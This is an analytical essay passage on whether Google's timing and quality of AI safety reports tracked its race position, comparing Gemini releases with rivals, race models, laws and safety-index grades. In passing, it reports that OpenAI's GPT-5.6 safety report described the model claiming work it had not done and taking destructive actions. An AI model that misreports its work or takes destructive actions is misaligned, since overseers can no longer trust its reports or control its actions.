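| Gemini 1.0 Pro, December 2023 | Behind | None | None, but two months for severe risks | No details | More results to follow |
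| Gemini Ultra, February 2024 | Behind | None | None | Yes, on a December version | Held back for safety checks |
| Image generator, February 2024 | Behind | None | Description of tests, no results | No details | Tuning for diversity went too far |
| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Behind in chatbots, ahead in search | None | No accuracy rate | A year of public trials | Rare questions, unreliable pages |
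| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | Slightly behind | None | 69 days | No details | No clear explanation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Level or just ahead | Hacking tests crossed an alert threshold | 22 days, and 34 for severe risks | No details | An "experimental" release |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Near the front | Weapons tests crossed an alert threshold | None | Interim results only | Extra safeguards as a precaution |
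| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Level or just ahead | Hacking tests crossed an alert threshold | None | Yes, on an earlier version | No critical level reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Near the front | Hacking results needed extra tests | None | No details | Built on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | Near the front | None | About none for the public, up to 13 days for defenders | Covered in the report | Defenders first |

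### Google's record while it was behind

Bard fits the claim best. Google's management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022 and opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023. In April, Bloomberg reported that an employee had called Bard "worse than useless" on an internal message board and asked the company not to launch it. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation team, then overruled a risk evaluation in which her reviewers had found Bard not ready. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited launch. On either account, Google went ahead against its reviewers' advice when it badly needed a product.

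Nine months later Google was still behind, yet it published a safety report on the day it launched Gemini and held back its strongest model for 64 days of further checks. By March 2025 it had drawn level, and it released Gemini 2.5 Pro with no safety results. From August 2025 its reports came out on time again, although its race position had hardly changed. The 69-day wait for the Gemini 2.0 Flash model card fits the race-position explanation better, because Google was still catching up that February. But seven weeks later Google did much the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the user rankings.

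Google's position in user numbers can't explain why its behaviour changed, even if its managers cared most about users, as a defender of the claim could argue. ChatGPT still had far more users than Gemini in March 2025, but Google also trailed on users when it delayed Ultra and when it published the Gemini 3 Pro report on time.

A better reply is that the effect of race position was delayed. Google reorganised for speed while it was behind, and the habits it formed may have outlasted the need for them. This would explain the spring of 2025, but not why the habits ended so quickly. Google was publishing on launch day again within five months.

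Documentation lag also doesn't measure the quality of the documents. Google's launch-day report of December 2023 had almost no results on severe risks, while the documents it eventually published on Gemini 2.5 Pro had many. The content of Google's reporting improved as the company caught up, as we would expect if the claim were right, though testing methods improved across the industry over the same period.

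### How close the race was

In the model of AI races that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, the closeness of the leaders to each other matters most. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each company in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system causes no disaster. A company receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and nothing if there is a disaster, where *e* is how much a company minds losing.

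Suppose every company knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a margin *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the runner-up will accept defeat as long as *s* is no greater than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *d*/*e*, capped at 1, without being overtaken. If *e* is 0.6, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.5, but a lead of 0.1 allows only about 0.17.

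In the model, the runner-up's safety is lower than the leader's by exactly the size of the gap, which gives some support to the claim about laggards. But a narrower gap also makes the winner less safe, whichever company it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews more recent models. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the industry's resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, companies find it harder to pace themselves when they can hide how capable their systems are.

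How close Google was to its rivals explains some of its record well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a narrow lead, which OpenAI threatened within weeks, so Google could have lost first place by delaying a few weeks. In December 2023 Google was too far behind to take the lead by rushing, so it could hold Ultra back without giving up a chance at first place. Bard's quick release is harder to explain this way, because Google was further behind then than at any later time.

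Gemini 3 Pro is harder still to explain by race position. Google published a safety report on the day it launched the model in November 2025. The race was close enough that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" of his own about two weeks later, according to press reports. He put off other projects, including advertising, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December and published a safety report with it. Both companies therefore reported on time under intense pressure, though OpenAI had just lost ground to Google. Haste may still have affected their testing in ways that a punctual report wouldn't reveal.

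Experimental evidence is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

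The two researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times higher if the opponent had just done so.

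The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe choices was weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first move. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead did not make another Unsafe choice less likely. Winners also tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers. Volunteers playing for small sums are a poor stand-in for a company with legal and reputational concerns, but the finding about opponents' moves is a reason to examine what Google's rivals did just before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

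### Rivals' reports in 2025

| Developer and model | Release | Position | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | At the front | About three weeks later |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Level or just ahead | 22 days later |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Early April | Behind | Short and thin |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 14 April | Leading company, but not its best model | None |
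| xAI, Grok 4 | 9 July | Ahead on most major benchmarks, by xAI's figures | None by 17 July |

OpenAI built Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on an early version of its o3 model. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary written soon after the launch, called the missing safety report "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments. OpenAI's defence was much like Google's two months later. In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published after the launch, OpenAI wrote that it had done rigorous safety testing before offering the tool to its Pro subscribers.

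OpenAI never promised a report on GPT-4.1, which at launch it offered only to developers (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). According to Nolan, the company argued that the model was not at the frontier because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. Google could not have used this excuse for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model. Nolan also wrote that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first card and drew similar criticism.

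xAI went furthest. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, reported that the company's own results had the model beating its rivals on most of the significant benchmarks. Eight days after the launch there was still no safety report, and xAI did not tell Fortune whether one existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". As an employee of a competitor, he had an interest in saying so, but the fact he was complaining about was not in dispute.

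Within six months, developers that were leading, level with the leaders and behind them all fell short on reporting. This is strong evidence that rank does not determine whether a company reports on time, and it suggests a shared cause. One possible cause is that each lapse made the next one easier. Deep Research came out seven weeks before Gemini 2.5 Pro, and anyone at Google who wanted to launch first and publish later could have cited it as a precedent, though no published account shows that anyone did.

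American politics is another possible explanation. President Trump took office in January 2025. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance argued for putting "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety, Nolan and Kahn reported, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that the pressure to be first and dominant had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. Google dropped its weapons pledge and softened its wording on pausing that February.

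The change of government may explain why standards slipped but not why they recovered, since the Trump administration was still in office when OpenAI published a report with GPT-5 and Google published one with Deep Think, both in August 2025. Standards also didn't slip at every company. According to Forkast, Anthropic has published safety documentation for every model since Claude 2, under the same president and against the same rivals. Politics probably reduced the consequences of a late report and left each company to decide how to respond.

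### Law, criticism and the merger

New legal duties fit the recovery better. Google agreed to sign the EU's code of practice two days before it released Deep Think, and it has published its reports on or near the day of public release ever since. But the law did not make the reports steadily better. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro was thin even though California's SB 53 was already in force.

xAI is a harder test, because it faced the same laws. In July 2026 the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 with no model card and no safety benchmarks of any kind, Forkast reported. OpenAI had published a detailed report on its own new model, GPT-5.6, which described the model claiming work it had not done and taking destructive actions. SB 53 had been in force for six months. In practice, these laws seem to have had most effect on companies that were already willing to report.

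Public criticism matches Google's behaviour in 2025 more closely than race position does, often to within days. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a week after Fortune's article of 9 April, replaced it with a fuller one within two weeks of Kevin Bankston's criticism, and named its outside testers on the day the parliamentarians' letter came out. Google may have planned some of this anyway, since it had told Fortune that a card was coming. The naming of the testers is the least likely to be a coincidence.

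Criticism may also explain why Google improved more steadily in some areas than others. Anyone can see on launch day whether a safety report exists, so a late one is embarrassing. Fewer people notice whether a company has described its outside testing. Google's reports have been on time since August 2025, and that November it named four outside testers, including the UK AISI, in its launch post for Gemini 3, though not in the safety report itself. Its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, three months later, did not mention outside testers. xAI faced criticism at least as harsh over Grok 4 and did the same thing a year later, so public pressure works only if a company cares about its reputation for safety.

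The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind explains the least about timing. If it had made Google more or less careful, the change should have lasted, but the merged laboratory delayed Ultra, rushed out Gemini 2.5 Pro and then reported on Gemini 3 Pro on time. The transfer of the Gemini app to DeepMind in October 2024 is a better explanation, because it came between Ultra and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sundar Pichai had justified it partly by faster deployment. But the same organisation later published its reports on time.

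The reorganisation probably mattered more for its effect on who could object to a release. In 2023 a separate team of reviewers could write that Bard was not ready, though Gennai could overrule them. DeepMind's own Launch Review forum now approves models, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives.

A close race and a run of lapses elsewhere therefore best explain why the Gemini 2.5 Pro report was late. Criticism, reinforced by the approach of new laws, best explains why Google stopped publishing its reports late. Google's rank in the race mainly helps explain Bard.

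### Google's grades in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year, is a broader check on Google than the company's release dates. The institute's staff collect public documents and send each company a questionnaire. A panel of six to eight academics and governance specialists then grades each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Reviewers grade companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, and decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The overall score averages the six grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

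| Edition | Evidence up to | Google DeepMind | Google's rank | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 27 November 2024 | D+ (1.55) | 2nd of 6 | 1.32 | 2.13 |
| July 2025 | 24 June 2025 | C− (1.76) | 3rd of 7 | 2.10 | 2.64 |
| December 2025 | 8 November 2025 | C (2.08) | 3rd of 8 | 2.31 | 2.67 |
| July 2026 | 3 June 2026 | C (2.01) | 3rd of 9 | 2.28 | 2.66 |

These scores are weak evidence that Google became more careful as it caught up. Its score rose by 0.46 over the four editions, but Anthropic's rose by 0.53 and OpenAI's by 0.96, and neither of those companies had been trailing. Google also lost second place to OpenAI between December 2024 and July 2025, the same months in which Gemini drew level.

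OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind partly by publishing its whistleblowing policy and sharing information with the Future of Life Institute, according to *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Google DeepMind did not return the institute's questionnaire that summer. It did for the December edition, and the institute listed this first among the company's improvements. Some of the movement in the scores therefore reflects how much companies cooperated with the institute, which is a form of openness but has little to do with how safe their models are.

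The reviewers' reasons changed as Google's documents changed. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), they praised Google's watermark for AI-generated content and its models' resistance to jailbreaks, but thought the Frontier Safety Framework lacked detail. They also thought Alphabet's pursuit of profit limited DeepMind's freedom to put safety first. In July 2025 the institute advised Google to publish test results for models without their safety guardrails, spend more on outside testing and improve coordination between DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team.

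By December the advice included that Google stop choosing and paying its own outside evaluators and lobby less against state AI safety laws. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Google with a framework that covered more risks. Its reviewers also criticised Google for the lack of a formal audit, for weaker wording on pausing, and over lawsuits that linked it to deaths and self-harm among users of the chatbot company Character.AI. They placed Google slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI on the detail of its model cards but far ahead of the other companies.

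The index provides little evidence about whether companies publish safety results on time. For the July 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence from the day before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro until a week after the technical report came out. Google's best grade in that edition was a B for information sharing, but none of the six indicators in that area measured timeliness. Its information-sharing grade fell to a C in December, after the institute had increased the number of indicators to ten, so the new indicators may explain the drop as much as anything Google did.

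Comparisons between companies provide the best support for the claim about laggards. The first edition included scores from LMArena's user rankings as of 1 November 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the three highest-rated chatbots and the three best safety scores. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) described a growing divide between these three and the rest.

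This may have more to do with resources than with race pressure. The same three companies had the most established safety research, and Google could pay for both a leading model and a large safety team. Among the three, OpenAI had the highest-rated chatbot but the lowest safety score. According to Hardin, the panel worried that competition was leading companies to prioritize safety less, but it did not limit this worry to companies that were behind.

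The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies publish, cannot verify their statements, and often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The panel's membership has also changed, and the number of indicators went from 42 to 33, then 35, then 37. Given these limits and changes, the drop in Google's score from 2.08 to 2.01 is too small to mean anything. The institute's campaigning also gives it a reason to judge voluntary practice inadequate, although it publishes its evidence and leaves the grading to outsiders.

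### Limits of the comparison

There are only about a dozen cases, and all concern one company. Google's race position improved steadily over the period, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other things that changed over time, such as better testing methods, new laws and greater public interest in AI. A company that fell from first place to third would be a better test. OpenAI in December 2025 comes closest, but it had lost only a little ground.

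More is known about internal warnings over Bard than over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google staff talked to Bloomberg about Bard in 2023 and nobody has given a comparable account of the later model. Perhaps fewer people objected to Gemini 2.5 Pro, or perhaps fewer were in a position to object after Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team. This gap in the evidence may make Google's later conduct look better than it was, which favours the claim that the company grew more careful as it caught up.

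The failures also changed. In 2023 and 2024 they were mostly false answers and offensive pictures, which users could see. From 2025 they were mostly late or incomplete reports on hacking and weapons risks that had not caused harm and might never do so. There is no common scale for comparing advice to put glue on pizza with a month's silence about an alert threshold. A reader who cares mainly about severe risks could reasonably think that Google did worse in March 2025 than at any time while it was behind its rivals.
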